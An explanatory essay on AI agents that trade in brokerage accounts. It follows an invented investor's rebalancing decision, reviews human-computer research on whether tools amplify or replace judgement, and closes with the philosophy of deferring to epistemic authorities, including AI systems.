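# AI agents in financial decisions: whether they extend a person's judgement or replace it

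## What financial AI agents do and how people use them

A financial AI agent is an AI system that can answer questions about money and carry out transactions for its user, such as buying shares. It is built on a language model, the kind of program that produces the text replies in ChatGPT and Claude. During 2026 several brokers, the firms through which private individuals buy and sell investments, began to let customers connect a language model to an account and have it trade for them. Banks and hedge funds had automated much of their trading long before. The arrangement is new for most private investors, although many already asked chatbots about money.

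### One decision under three arrangements

Much depends on which part of a decision the person hands over to an agent. Anna, an invented investor, is 52 and saving for retirement. Some years ago she put $60,000 into a share fund and $40,000 into a bond fund, because the risk of a 60/40 split seemed tolerable. Shares have since done well and bonds badly, so she now has $84,000 in shares and $36,000 in bonds, a 70/30 split. To rebalance, or return to her 60/40 target, she would sell $12,000 of the share fund and put the money into bonds. The calculation is easy, but deciding whether to rebalance is harder, because the sale may bring a tax bill, shares may keep rising, and she chose 60/40 when retirement was further off.

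Anna can ask a chatbot to explain her options. It calculates that if shares fell by 30% and bonds held steady, she would lose $25,200 with her current holdings and $21,600 after rebalancing, and it explains when a sale is taxable. She then decides whether to rebalance and places any orders herself. She can instead ask the chatbot for a recommendation. She types in her age and holdings, and it recommends selling $12,000 of shares this week. She can refuse, and she still places the orders, but the chatbot has weighed the options for her. She can also give an agent a single instruction to trade, and it places both orders.

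Explanation and recommendation are both decision support, because the user still makes the decision. If Anna leaves the trade to an agent, she is delegating, which means giving another party the power to decide or act within set limits. How much she delegates depends on her wording. If she says "Return to 60/40", the agent only carries out the trades, but if she says "Keep my savings at a sensible level of risk", it also chooses the split, which is the difficult part.

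*The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field for the American nonprofit FinRegLab, describes agentic AI as systems that pursue a broad goal and may need little from a person beyond the goal itself. It adds that firms sometimes apply the word "agent" loosely to chatbots that give financial advice but cannot act on it. Of the systems Anna might use, only the one that places her orders is an agent in the stricter sense.

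Automated investing is older than AI agents. A robo-adviser, a service that builds and rebalances a portfolio by rules, would have corrected the drift in Anna's portfolio without consulting her, for instance by trading whenever shares strayed more than five percentage points from the target. Given the same holdings and rules, it makes the same trades every time. A language model interprets instructions in ordinary words and can take in news or analysts' opinions, but it draws its output from a probability distribution, as Quick and colleagues point out, so the same request may get a somewhat different answer on another day.

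### How an agent reaches a brokerage account

A language model on its own only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into trades. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American app-based broker, describes how to connect an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI programs to outside services. Anna adds the address of Robinhood's MCP server to the AI application she already uses, logs in to Robinhood, and opens a separate account for the agent. The agent can then read the balances, holdings and order history of all her Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the separate one. If the savings in her ordinary account have drifted to 70% shares, the agent can tell her, but it can't trade them until she moves them to the separate account.

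The server offers the model a list of tools, small operations that the model can request by name. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten in June 2026. Suppose Anna has moved her savings to Robinhood, and both of her funds trade on an exchange like ordinary shares (at first the agent could handle nothing else). She types an instruction to restore the 60/40 split. The model requests her positions and current prices from the server, then plans to sell $12,000 of one fund and use the money to buy $12,000 of the other. It can ask the server to simulate each order and return any warnings before it requests the actual trade. Robinhood then processes the orders, notifies Anna on her phone of every trade, and keeps a running record in its app, as Robinhood (2026) explained when it launched the service.

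Anna's settings determine whether she sees the plan before the trades go through. She can let the agent trade without asking her, under terms that leave her responsible for the losses. No step in this process tests whether 60% in shares is the right figure for a woman of 52. The simulation covers only the order, and Robinhood says it does not supervise or audit the outside agents that customers connect.

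### The launches of 2026

In November 2025, the New York broker Public began letting customers use AI to build a share index to their own specification, for a fee of 0.49% (Axios, *Public launches AI-powered brokerage*, 2025). On 31 March 2026, it began releasing agents to selected members (Public, 2026). The customer describes a task in ordinary words, answers follow-up questions from the software until the triggers and conditions are precise, and then switches the agent on. In one of Public's examples, the agent moves any checking account balance above $20,000 into investments. Public promises that the agent will carry out the strategy exactly as the customer defined it.

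SoFi (2026), an American financial services company, announced a similar product, Composer, on 23 June. AI helps the customer write a set of rules and test them against past prices, and the rules then run automatically. SoFi contrasts this with tools in which an AI keeps making the trading decisions. For Anna, either product would amount to a robo-adviser whose rules she had dictated. With Composer, she could instead choose from more than 2,000 strategies that other users built. In SoFi's example, an investor who feels he missed a rally in AI shares finds a ready-made strategy for the sector, looks over its past results and deploys it within seconds.

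Moomoo, Robinhood and Coinbase let customers plug in their own AI agent, which may still be making choices at the moment of the trade. Moomoo (2026) launched its link in Malaysia on 10 April, and its Singapore announcement (Moomoo, 2026) is dated 14 April. According to Moomoo's undated American announcement, customers start with simulated trading. Robinhood opened share trading to outside agents on 27 May and added options shortly afterwards, according to Finder, a financial comparison company. Some of the uses that Robinhood proposed are mechanical, but an agent that moves a portfolio of semiconductor companies "toward the strongest opportunities" has to judge which those are. Rebalancing was among the first uses. In Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), Robinhood executive Abhishek Fatehpuria mentioned customers who were doing it.

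The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). In an example from Coinbase that is close to Anna's case, a customer names a target mix of three cryptocurrencies, and the agent works towards it over several months, with orders that take effect if prices drop by 5%, 10% or 15%. Coinbase likens the arrangement to giving someone a gift card instead of the keys to a bank account. That comparison overstated the limits on the agent at launch, because customers could confine it to a separate portfolio but could also give it access to their main account, and exact caps on trade size were still to come. Coinbase's app also contains a separate product, a registered automated adviser that makes recommendations.

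On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, which spares customers the technical setup. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off, and agents that work continuously or on a schedule are "coming soon".

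Only a small share of customers use agents so far. More than 150,000 Robinhood customers opened agent accounts between May and late September, about one in 190 of the 28.7 million who had money in their accounts at the end of September (Robinhood, 2026), and some of those agent accounts may be inactive. Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that agents could execute some 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year. McDonald has a commercial interest in that forecast, but the small share of customers at Robinhood doesn't rule it out, because volume counts trades and a few very active customers can make a great many of them.

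### What people asked of chatbots in 2025

The best available record of what people hand over dates from just before these launches. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, analysed about 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India typed into ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The researchers, who work at the consultancy Stripe Partners, cut long sessions into conversations on a single topic. They trained one classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to pick out the conversations about finance, and a second to label what the user was trying to get done. Each aim belongs to one of three levels of decision authority:

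- **Inform:** the AI supplies facts or explanations, as when a user asks how compound interest works.
- **Shape:** the AI analyses or advises in a way that bears on the user's choice, as when a user asks whether to refinance a mortgage.
- **Act:** the AI carries something out, as when a user tells it to find the best savings account and move the money there.

Anna's three arrangements match these levels closely. About half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one conversation about financial services during the three-month study. The shares of those conversations at each level were as follows.

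| Level | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can contain several aims. Very few conversations were at the act level. Based on the published shares, there were roughly 45 American and 13 Indian ones, out of some 28,000 conversations about finance. Nearly all of these were tasks with set instructions, such as budgeting and tracking. The share of requests that left the AI both to choose and to execute rounded to zero in both countries.

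Requests for advice, however, were common. Users asked for the best product or strategy in 14.4% of American and 17.7% of Indian finance conversations, most often about investments. Bilal and colleagues conclude that AI supports financial judgement while users keep the final authority. Their data support this only in a narrow sense, because they show what people typed but not what they did next. If Anna asks what to sell, her conversation counts as "shape" whether she sells exactly what the AI suggests or finds a flaw in the advice and ignores it. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments on whether people follow advice.

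The near absence of delegation is also weak evidence about what people want, because they had little opportunity to delegate. The conversations date from August to October 2025, before any of the brokers' launches, when the ordinary chatbot could not access a brokerage account. In September, Quick and colleagues noted that even OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which was built to take actions, had been trained to refuse bank transfers.

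The sample is skewed. Participants volunteered their chat histories for payment, and people willing to sell a record of their questions about money may differ from those who aren't. Participants were also young. Among the Americans, 58% were between 18 and 34, compared with 29% of the adult population, and 89% of the Indians were in that age group. The data include few investors of Anna's age.

Another weakness is the second classifier's training data. Real requests for action were so rare that the researchers had another language model write between 82% and 96% of the training examples for the three aims at the act level. A classifier trained on synthetic requests can miss real ones that people word differently, and the researchers tested it on a slice of the same mixed material. Even if the classifier missed four requests in every five, however, the American share would rise to only 1.5%.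 The study gives a usable baseline for a period when chatbots could discuss a portfolio but seldom change it.

### Two rival claims

Brokers say that agents give ordinary people abilities they lacked. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, speaks of tools once reserved for hedge funds and big banks, and Semafor likewise saw a chance for anyone with an account to compete more closely with institutions. Some customers agree. In a Hindustan Times story, Angel Gutierrez, an options trader who built an agent to decide when to sell, described it as "a software version of me with no emotions". Another user in the story said his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. A few satisfied users over a few months can't show that agents improve returns, but the claim that agents give people new abilities doesn't depend only on returns. For example, Anna could have an agent check her split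 every day, which she would never do herself, and carry out a plan she made while calm.

The opposing claim is that an agent makes its user follow a single source. If Anna asks a model how to split her investments, relies on it to read the news and lets it place the orders, she has little besides her phone notifications to help her catch its mistakes. Her neighbours may be relying on the same model in the same way. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who calls agents a breakthrough for individual investors, warned in that story that agents working from the same public data could crowd into similar positions. Robinhood has offered its in-app agents to millions of customers, and according to Roberts, the models they can choose from come from two companies.

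## The difference between amplifying judgement and replacing it

A tool amplifies a person's judgement when it helps her judge more effectively, and replaces it when it judges for her. These definitions are simple, but it is harder to tell in a given case whether she is still judging. Writers on computing have proposed different criteria since 1960, and a tool can count as an amplifier by one criterion and a replacement by another.

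### From symbiosis to the abacus

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, form hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He based this partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957, though he admitted that one person was an inadequate sample. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, for instance by looking things up or plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he had been choosing problems by how much clerical work they required, so a machine that did this work could widen his choice of problems as well as save him time.

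Licklider also described a bad version of the partnership. In some large automated systems of his day, human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers could not feasibly automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Anna would be in that position if her only remaining task were to move money into the account where her agent trades.

For Licklider, then, a machine amplifies judgement when the person sets the goals and judges the results. But he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. Language models can already suggest hypotheses and criticise a plan, which he reserved for people. His point about goals holds up better. A model can propose holding 60% in shares, but Anna has to tell it whether she would rather retire late or retire poor.

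The engineer Douglas Engelbart put more weight on understanding. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, he set out to use technology to help individuals directly with comprehending complex situations, isolating the factors that matter and solving problems. In a later version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he counted quicker and better comprehension among the gains. By that standard, a chatbot augments Anna's intellect if it calculates what a 30% fall in shares would cost her and she understands her risk better as a result. An agent that rebalances overnight solves a problem for her without adding to her comprehension. But Engelbart's definition leaves some room for such an agent, because it also covers a person's capability to derive solutions.

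By the 1980s, engineers were building expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning to produce a solution. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods of the Westinghouse research centre examined a typical design, in which the user starts a session, enters data when prompted, and accepts or overrides the machine's answer. He argued that this leaves the user with two jobs, gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers. The filtering is difficult because it takes some expertise to recognise a wrong answer, and a person who only receives answers may have no way to develop or keep that expertise. She could work out her own solution and compare the two, but then she and the machine are both doing the same task, when they might have contributed different things.

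Woods wanted machines that help a person work through a decision. He drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of people who consulted human advisers about university computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for a few facts and handed over a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the one the person had. In the better sessions, the two worked out together which facts mattered and what the problem was. Anna could easily have an unsatisfactory session with a chatbot if she asks how to get back to 60/40, when she may need to know whether a split she chose years ago still suits her. The kind of adviser Woods favoured would answer questions such as "What would happen if I sold?" and "What are the side effects?", or criticise a plan she had drafted.

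Woods and his colleagues Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett contrasted the machine as prosthesis with the machine as instrument. A prosthesis makes up for something the user is assumed to lack, while an instrument makes a competent person more effective. Woods thought designers were almost always wrong to assume an incompetent user, because person and machine usually each have part of the necessary knowledge. This is less obvious for private investors than for the professionals he had in mind, but even a novice knows when she hopes to retire. These terms have never had settled meanings. Neufeld, Callele and colleagues report in *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses* that Ken Ford and Patrick Hayes used "cognitive prostheses" for machines that amplify human ability instead of replacing it, which is nearly the reverse of Woods's usage.

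In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes two kinds of cognitive artefact by what people can do once the tool is gone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines cognitive artefacts as artificial devices designed to aid some mental process. Krakauer calls the abacus complementary because expert users can put it away and calculate with a mental model of it. A mechanical calculator is competitive, because people who lose it are no better at arithmetic than when they started. He also puts satellite navigation and the machine learning behind phone apps in the competitive group. He says both kinds amplify intelligence while they are in use, but people also learn from using an abacus, and he thinks competitive tools endanger that benefit.

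The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), found these definitions imprecise and looked more closely at the calculator. Its algorithm is hidden, so its user can't recreate the steps in her head. A chatbot might show its user the steps or hide them. If it shows Anna how to work out the $12,000 sale, she can do the sum herself next year, but an agent that only reports a completed trade doesn't teach her how.

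*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws the same contrast in terms of how competent people are without the tool. A map leaves its user with knowledge of the area, while research has associated satellite navigation with poorer formation of spatial memory. The user of Krakauer's calculator misses a chance to learn, but the navigation research raises the more serious possibility that a tool could leave a person less competent than she was before using it.

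### Four functions and five levels

These writers mostly judge a tool as a whole, yet one tool can do several jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave engineers a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. Anna's options look like this:

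| Function | Chatbot that explains | Chatbot that recommends | Agent told "Return to 60/40" | Agent told "Keep my savings at a sensible level of risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Mostly Anna | Mostly Anna | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Chatbot | Chatbot | Agent | Agent |
| Choosing | Anna | Chatbot proposes, Anna decides | Anna | Agent |
| Acting | Anna | Anna | Agent | Agent |

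An agent told to return Anna's portfolio to 60/40 can therefore take over less of her judgement than a chatbot that recommends a sale but can't place an order.

Automating one function can also amplify another. Suppose an agent checks Anna's split every day and tells her when shares pass 65%. It has replaced her in gathering information, and she is now better informed when she chooses. Licklider hoped for much the same when he proposed giving clerical work to machines.

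However, the functions affect one another. If the agent also selects the news that Anna reads, it influences her choice even though she makes it. If it shows her many reports on rising shares and none on the tax on selling, she will tend to hold on. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They recommend that designers judge each setting first by its effects on the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

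More recent schemes for AI agents start from the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, set out five levels, at which the user is in turn an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when she wants it. A collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent. A consultant lets the agent take the lead and gives her preferences when it asks. An approver mainly signs off on certain steps, and an observer can watch the agent and switch it off. Feng and colleagues argue that the designer chooses the level, and that it is separate from how capable the model is. For example, a customer who turns off trade approval in Robinhood's in-app agent goes from approver to observer, while the model behind the agent stays the same.

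A single level is easier to print on a label than four settings, but it doesn't show who picks the split. If Anna turns off approval, she is classed as an observer whether she asked for a 60/40 split or for a sensible amount of risk. Neither scheme has a separate place for setting the goal. In the four-function scheme, someone must decide what the money is for before anyone can choose well among trades.

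### Three tests

The marks that these authors proposed can be turned into three tests of a tool:

- Performance: does the person decide better with the tool than without it?
- Removal: once the tool is gone, does she decide at least as well as she did before she had it?
- Goals: does she still set the goals, and does she see reasons to change them?

The performance test is close to Engelbart's standard and to that of Woods, who wanted person and machine together to outperform either alone. The removal test comes from Krakauer but is less strict, since a calculator passes it as long as its user's arithmetic gets no worse. The goals test follows Licklider but adds that a person controls a goal only nominally if she set it ten years ago and has heard nothing since that might change her mind.

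A tool can improve Anna's results without amplifying her judgement, for example by making every choice for her and making it well. Failing the performance test is therefore more informative than passing it, because a tool that leaves her decisions no better hasn't amplified her judgement, however much she learns from it or enjoys being in charge.

The removal test deserves more weight for some tools than for others. Someone who has forgotten long division since buying a calculator fails it, but few people would mind, because calculators rarely make mistakes and one is usually within reach. But the user of an investment agent may have to notice its errors, which takes some of the competence the test measures, and she may lose access to the agent when a broker changes its terms or withdraws the product.

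### Four financial cases

Suppose Anna pays $500 a month automatically into an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index instead of picking among them. The fund entirely replaces her judgement about which shares to buy, but it helps her as a saver. She will probably do better than if she chose companies in her spare time, because the fund is cheap and she avoids mistakes in picking and timing. She learns little about companies, but she is no worse at choosing them than before. She also still sets her own goals. The most likely reasons to change the $500, such as losing her job or needing a new roof, come from her own life, so she is unlikely to miss them.

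A stop-loss order instructs a broker to sell if the price falls to a set level. Anna has $84,000 in her share fund. If she sets the level 20% below the current price, the order takes effect when her holding is worth $67,200, though she may get less if the price is falling fast. Whether the order helps her depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have panicked and sold after a 35% fall, at $54,600, the order has saved her up to $12,600. If she would have held on and the price recovered within a month, it has made her sell low, and she must now decide when to buy back. The order doesn't weaken her skills, because she still had to choose the level. She can also cancel it before it takes effect. But it sells whether the fall is lasting or caused by a false rumour, so in a sudden drop it will carry out her earlier judgement before she has a chance to form a new one.

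A target-date pension fund shifts its holdings from shares to bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. For a saver who would never rebalance, that is probably an improvement. After 15 years, though, she may not know how much of her money is in shares, and if her employer dropped the fund, she would be about as unprepared to decide that herself as she was at the start, with far more money at stake. The fund does worse on the goals test, because it responds only to a date and takes no account of a divorce, an inheritance or a wish to stop work at 60 unless the saver changes funds. Little prompts her to do so while everything runs smoothly. In many workplace schemes, she never chose the fund, because her employer enrolled her in it by default.

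The instruction "Invest this well" is the hardest of the four to judge. "Well" might mean the largest sum at 67, a steady income, or no loss greater than 10%, and the agent has to choose one meaning before it can compare investments. If it chooses without telling her, Anna fails the goals test. The performance test is also hard to apply, because she has no stated goal to measure the result against. A gain of 12% over a year would look like a success, but she might have refused the risk that produced it had she known about it.

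The same three words would lead to a different result if the agent answered with questions. It could ask when she will need the money and how large a fall in value she could bear, then show her what follows from each answer. She might discover that two of her goals conflict. This would help her formulate the problem, as Woods and Licklider wanted. Follow-up questions aren't enough on their own, however. Public's software asks them too, but a person can state the trigger for a trade to the cent without having thought about what the money is for.

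How much a product does without asking is therefore a poor guide to how much judgement it replaces. The index fund makes its purchases every month without asking, yet it does well on all three tests. An agent that asks Anna to approve each trade could still have chosen her goal for her.

### Choosing to delegate

*Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (Danaher, 2018) weighs the main objections to handing everyday mental tasks to software. Critics say that doing so dehumanises people, weakens their minds, robs them of autonomy and can erode the virtues on which relationships depend. Danaher takes several of these objections seriously but finds none decisive. Autonomy is, roughly, a person's ability to run her own life by reasons she accepts as hers. An assistant threatens autonomy when it hides options or steers the user towards ends she would reject. But people have always let others narrow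 their choices, and someone who faces several thousand investment funds may be more in control once software has cut them to five. Danaher concludes that the concerns have to be worked through separately for each use.

Defenders of delegation can also argue that choosing to delegate takes judgement. If Anna hires an accountant to do her taxes, few people would think she has surrendered her autonomy. If she knows that she sells in a panic whenever markets fall, she shows good judgement by handing the trades to an AI agent. Insisting that she make every decision herself would override her own view of how to spend her time.

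This is a good answer to the charge that delegation always destroys autonomy, but it doesn't show that delegation amplifies judgement, since Anna can freely choose to have her judgement replaced. It also depends on her having exercised some judgement in delegating, which is true only under certain conditions.

Anna must have made the choice herself. A saver whose employer placed her in a target-date fund may be well served, but merely leaving the money there does not express a judgement about it. Anna also needs some idea of what she is handing over and grounds for thinking that the agent will do it better. She can find those grounds without being an expert, by comparing fees, reading an independent review or trying the agent on a small sum, much as people choose a surgeon without being able to operate. The instruction "Return to 60/40" easily meets this condition, but "Invest this well"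 meets it only if she knows roughly what the agent will take "well" to mean.

Finally, she must be able to take the decision back. Every broker's app has some way to disconnect an agent, but that is of limited use to someone who wouldn't know what to do next. She must either be competent enough to decide for herself or have another adviser to turn to. This condition can lapse without anyone noticing. When Anna connects an agent at 52, she has recently managed her own portfolio and can judge whether to keep using it. By 60 she may have forgotten how, and her original choice, though sound, is weak evidence that she would make it again.

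A review date would help. Anna could tell the agent to stop trading each January until she has restated her target and her reasons for it, which would take her perhaps an hour a year. But the value of the review depends on her reasons. If the only reason she can give for holding 60% in shares is that the agent recommended it, the recommendation has become what philosophers call a preemptive reason, one that replaces her own reasons instead of being weighed with them.

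## When an adviser becomes an authority

The idea of a preemptive reason comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wanted to know when a person is right to obey someone else. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz says the difficulty is justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". His solution, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs. By following it, they act better on the reasons they already have than they would by deciding for themselves.

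Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town and the fire chief orders everyone to leave by the north road. The residents already had a reason to escape, and the chief knows where the fire is. A resident who weighs the order against her hunch that the south road is quicker gives up the benefit of having a chief. Raz concluded that a directive should replace the reasons it depends on. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another".

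The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in a 2012 book. On her view, an authority's belief gives Anna a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces her other reasons on the question. If an accountant tells Anna that selling her share fund will bring a tax bill, she believes it because he said so, and she stops relying on a magazine article she half remembers.

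*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the debate that followed, quotes Zagzebski's two tests for recognising an authority. Anna should treat the accountant as one if she conscientiously judges that believing him, rather than working it out herself, is more likely either to give her the truth or to give her a belief that survives her own reflection. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017), a reply to reviewers, describes this kind of self-reflection as central to her book.

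McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, doubts that a belief alone can have authority in Raz's sense. An authority gives people new reasons by doing something, such as issuing an order. Someone who copies her neighbour's gardening isn't obeying him, because he hasn't told her to do anything. By that standard, a SoFi customer who deploys another user's strategy is only imitating them. McMyler finds authority more plausible when one person tells another that something is so, and he notes that Raz allowed for it in expert advice. A chatbot's recommendation to sell $12,000 of shares this week at least takes the form of such advice.

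### The track-record argument

Anna could give an adviser's view a great deal of weight without letting it replace her own. Raz and Zagzebski think she should go further, and their main argument is about track records:

1. On questions of this kind, the adviser is right more often than I am.
2. If I mix in my own view, I will sometimes depart from the adviser's, and I will usually be wrong when I do.
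3. So I should substitute the adviser's view for mine.

Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of every 100 decisions about whether to buy a share, and an investor working alone is right in 60. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 44 of the 100. The adviser will be right in 32 of those cases and the investor in 12. An investor who always follows the adviser is right 80 times, while one who tosses a coin whenever they disagree is right about 70 times. Only full deference brings her performance, in Raz's phrase, "to the level of the authority".

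The first premise is a factual claim about the adviser, and an investor may have little evidence for it. The second holds only if she can't tell the 12 cases from the 32. If she can identify some of the cases in which she is right, perhaps because she works in the industry, she will do better to trust herself in those and follow the adviser in the rest. The argument therefore supports deference only where she has no good way to spot the adviser's mistakes, which is a narrower conclusion than Zagzebski's.

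Grundmann prefers a different argument in *Preemptive Authority*. An expert has normally considered all the evidence a layperson has, and weighed it more skilfully. If the layperson adds that evidence to the expert's verdict, her view will differ at least slightly from the expert's, and the difference is probably a mistake. For example, she may have counted the same evidence twice.

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann call the expert's belief an undercutting defeater, meaning information that makes other evidence unusable. Grundmann gives the example of a man who sees widgets that look red, then learns from a colleague that a red light is shining on them. However closely he looks, their appearance is no longer evidence that they are red.

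Grundmann's argument doesn't work if the layperson has reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence could reasonably support more than one answer. He considers these exceptions atypical, but they are common in personal finance. For example, Anna may know that her employer is about to close her office, which an agent can't learn from her brokerage account. And two competent advisers could look at the same portfolio and recommend different allocations, such as 50% and 60% in shares.

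### Objections and replies

Critics of preemption point out that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński eventually complied, but he may have had good reasons for his plan that the instructor had never considered.

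Constantin and Grundmann think a layperson should generally assume that the authority has already considered her reasons. But if she has a method at least as good as the authority's, they say, the question falls outside the authority's domain. When an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and a layperson sees none in a clear sky, the layperson can trust what she sees. Jäger replies that by this reasoning the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson looked up and saw the comet, even though the prediction was correct. This weakens their description of the case more than their advice, since both sides agree that the layperson should use what she sees.

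Katherine Dormandy's objection, which Jäger also reports, concerns cases where the adviser and the client agree. Suppose Anna has a good reason of her own to hold more bonds, and then learns that her adviser agrees. Zagzebski's rule requires her to stop basing her belief on that reason and to base it on the adviser's word alone. Dormandy argues that two reasons usually support a belief better than one. Anna's belief is more probable given both her own reason and the adviser's word than given the adviser's word alone, as long as the two are consistent, logically independent and don't make each other less likely.

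Preemptionists answer that this counts *r* twice, because the adviser has probably considered it already. Jäger thinks that even then Anna learns something new, which is that a better judge also finds *r* convincing. How much her reason adds depends largely on where she got it. If she and the adviser read the same newspaper, it adds little. But she still has a reason of her own to rely on if the adviser turns out to be a fraud.

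Jennifer Lackey worries about bad authorities. If a doctor's word replaces all of a patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds left for refusing the doctor's instruction to take 4,000 pills. Grundmann answers that an expert's judgement replaces only reasons that belong to the expert's field. The patient can still notice that other doctors disagree or that the advice contradicts itself. He doesn't think outrageousness alone is enough reason to reject a claim, because experts are sometimes right about things that seem absurd to a beginner.

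Lackey's harder case is a person who has chosen her authorities by bad standards because her whole community has gone wrong. Jäger concedes that outside checks may fail in that case. An investor who gets all her news from a forum devoted to one cryptocurrency is in a milder version of this position, because everyone she would ask for a second opinion agrees with the first. Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that no general policy works, whether it is always to add an authority's reasons to one's own or always to replace one's own reasons with the authority's.

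Jäger's own objection is that people lose understanding when an authority's judgement replaces their own. His article *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) contrasts a "Hobbesian" approach, in which people adopt the authority's belief, with a "Socratic" one, in which the authority also helps them see how their own considerations bear on the question. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were sound, not to abandon them. Woods made a similar case for advisers who help a client define the problem. Understanding takes time, however, and Anna may want to understand her level of risk but not the rules on reporting a sale to the tax office.

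Philosophers still disagree about how much of the preemption thesis is defensible. Hexsel defends a narrower version in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) considers what duties people would have towards experts if they gave up the thesis.

### Weighing two opinions

The main rival to preemption is the total evidence view, on which a person gives an authority's word heavy weight but considers it alongside her other reasons. The adviser who is right 80% of the time and the investor who is right 60% of the time can show how far the two views differ. Suppose their errors are independent and, before either of them speaks, buying a certain share is as likely to be right as wrong. The adviser says to buy, and the investor thinks she shouldn't.

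If an adviser is right 80% of the time and an investor 60%, and their errors are independent, they may still disagree, with the adviser saying buy and the investor saying don't. The probability that the adviser is right and the investor wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Given that they disagree, buying is therefore right with probability 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.73. If both had said buy, the figure would be 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86. An investor who preempts, ignoring her own opinion in favour of the adviser's, is 80% confident in both cases.

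| Basis of the investor's view | Her view | Chance that buying is right, on total evidence | On preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement that is right 60% of the time | Don't buy | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Judgement that is right 60% of the time | Buy | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Judgement that is right 78% of the time | Don't buy | 0.53 | 0.80, if the adviser is an authority |
| Private information that is right 90% of the time | Don't buy | 0.31 | Her information still counts |

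In the first two rows, both views favour the adviser's answer and differ only in confidence, but that difference can change what she should do. Suppose buying the share gains $1,000 if the adviser is right and loses $3,000 if the adviser is wrong. At a probability of 0.80, she would gain $200 on average, so she should buy. At about 0.73, she would lose about $90 on average, so she should not buy, even though the adviser is probably right.

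The third row uses figures from Jäger, who says that someone who is right 80% of the time isn't normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Most preemptionists could agree, but they then have to say how large the gap must be before the investor should drop her own view altogether. On the total evidence view, her opinion loses influence gradually as the gap grows.

For the last row, suppose a builder has warned the investor that her roof may not survive the winter, in which case she would have to sell the share at short notice. If information like this points to the right decision 90% of the time, the probability that not buying is right is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69, so she should overrule the adviser. Grundmann would let her count the warning too, because the adviser hasn't heard it.

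These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the investor got her opinion from another chatbot built on the same model, the two may make the same mistakes, and agreement between them should raise her confidence by less than the table shows. She will also rarely know either success rate.

### Deferring to an AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should treat AI systems as authorities of this kind. He thinks some systems may qualify, because he cares more about reliability than about whether a system has beliefs. He uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons.

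He sees its appeal. In narrow fields, some systems are more accurate than people, never tire and can improve quickly. He adds that they work without social or economic pressures, but this is doubtful for an agent in a broker's app, because the broker has an interest in how often its customers trade.

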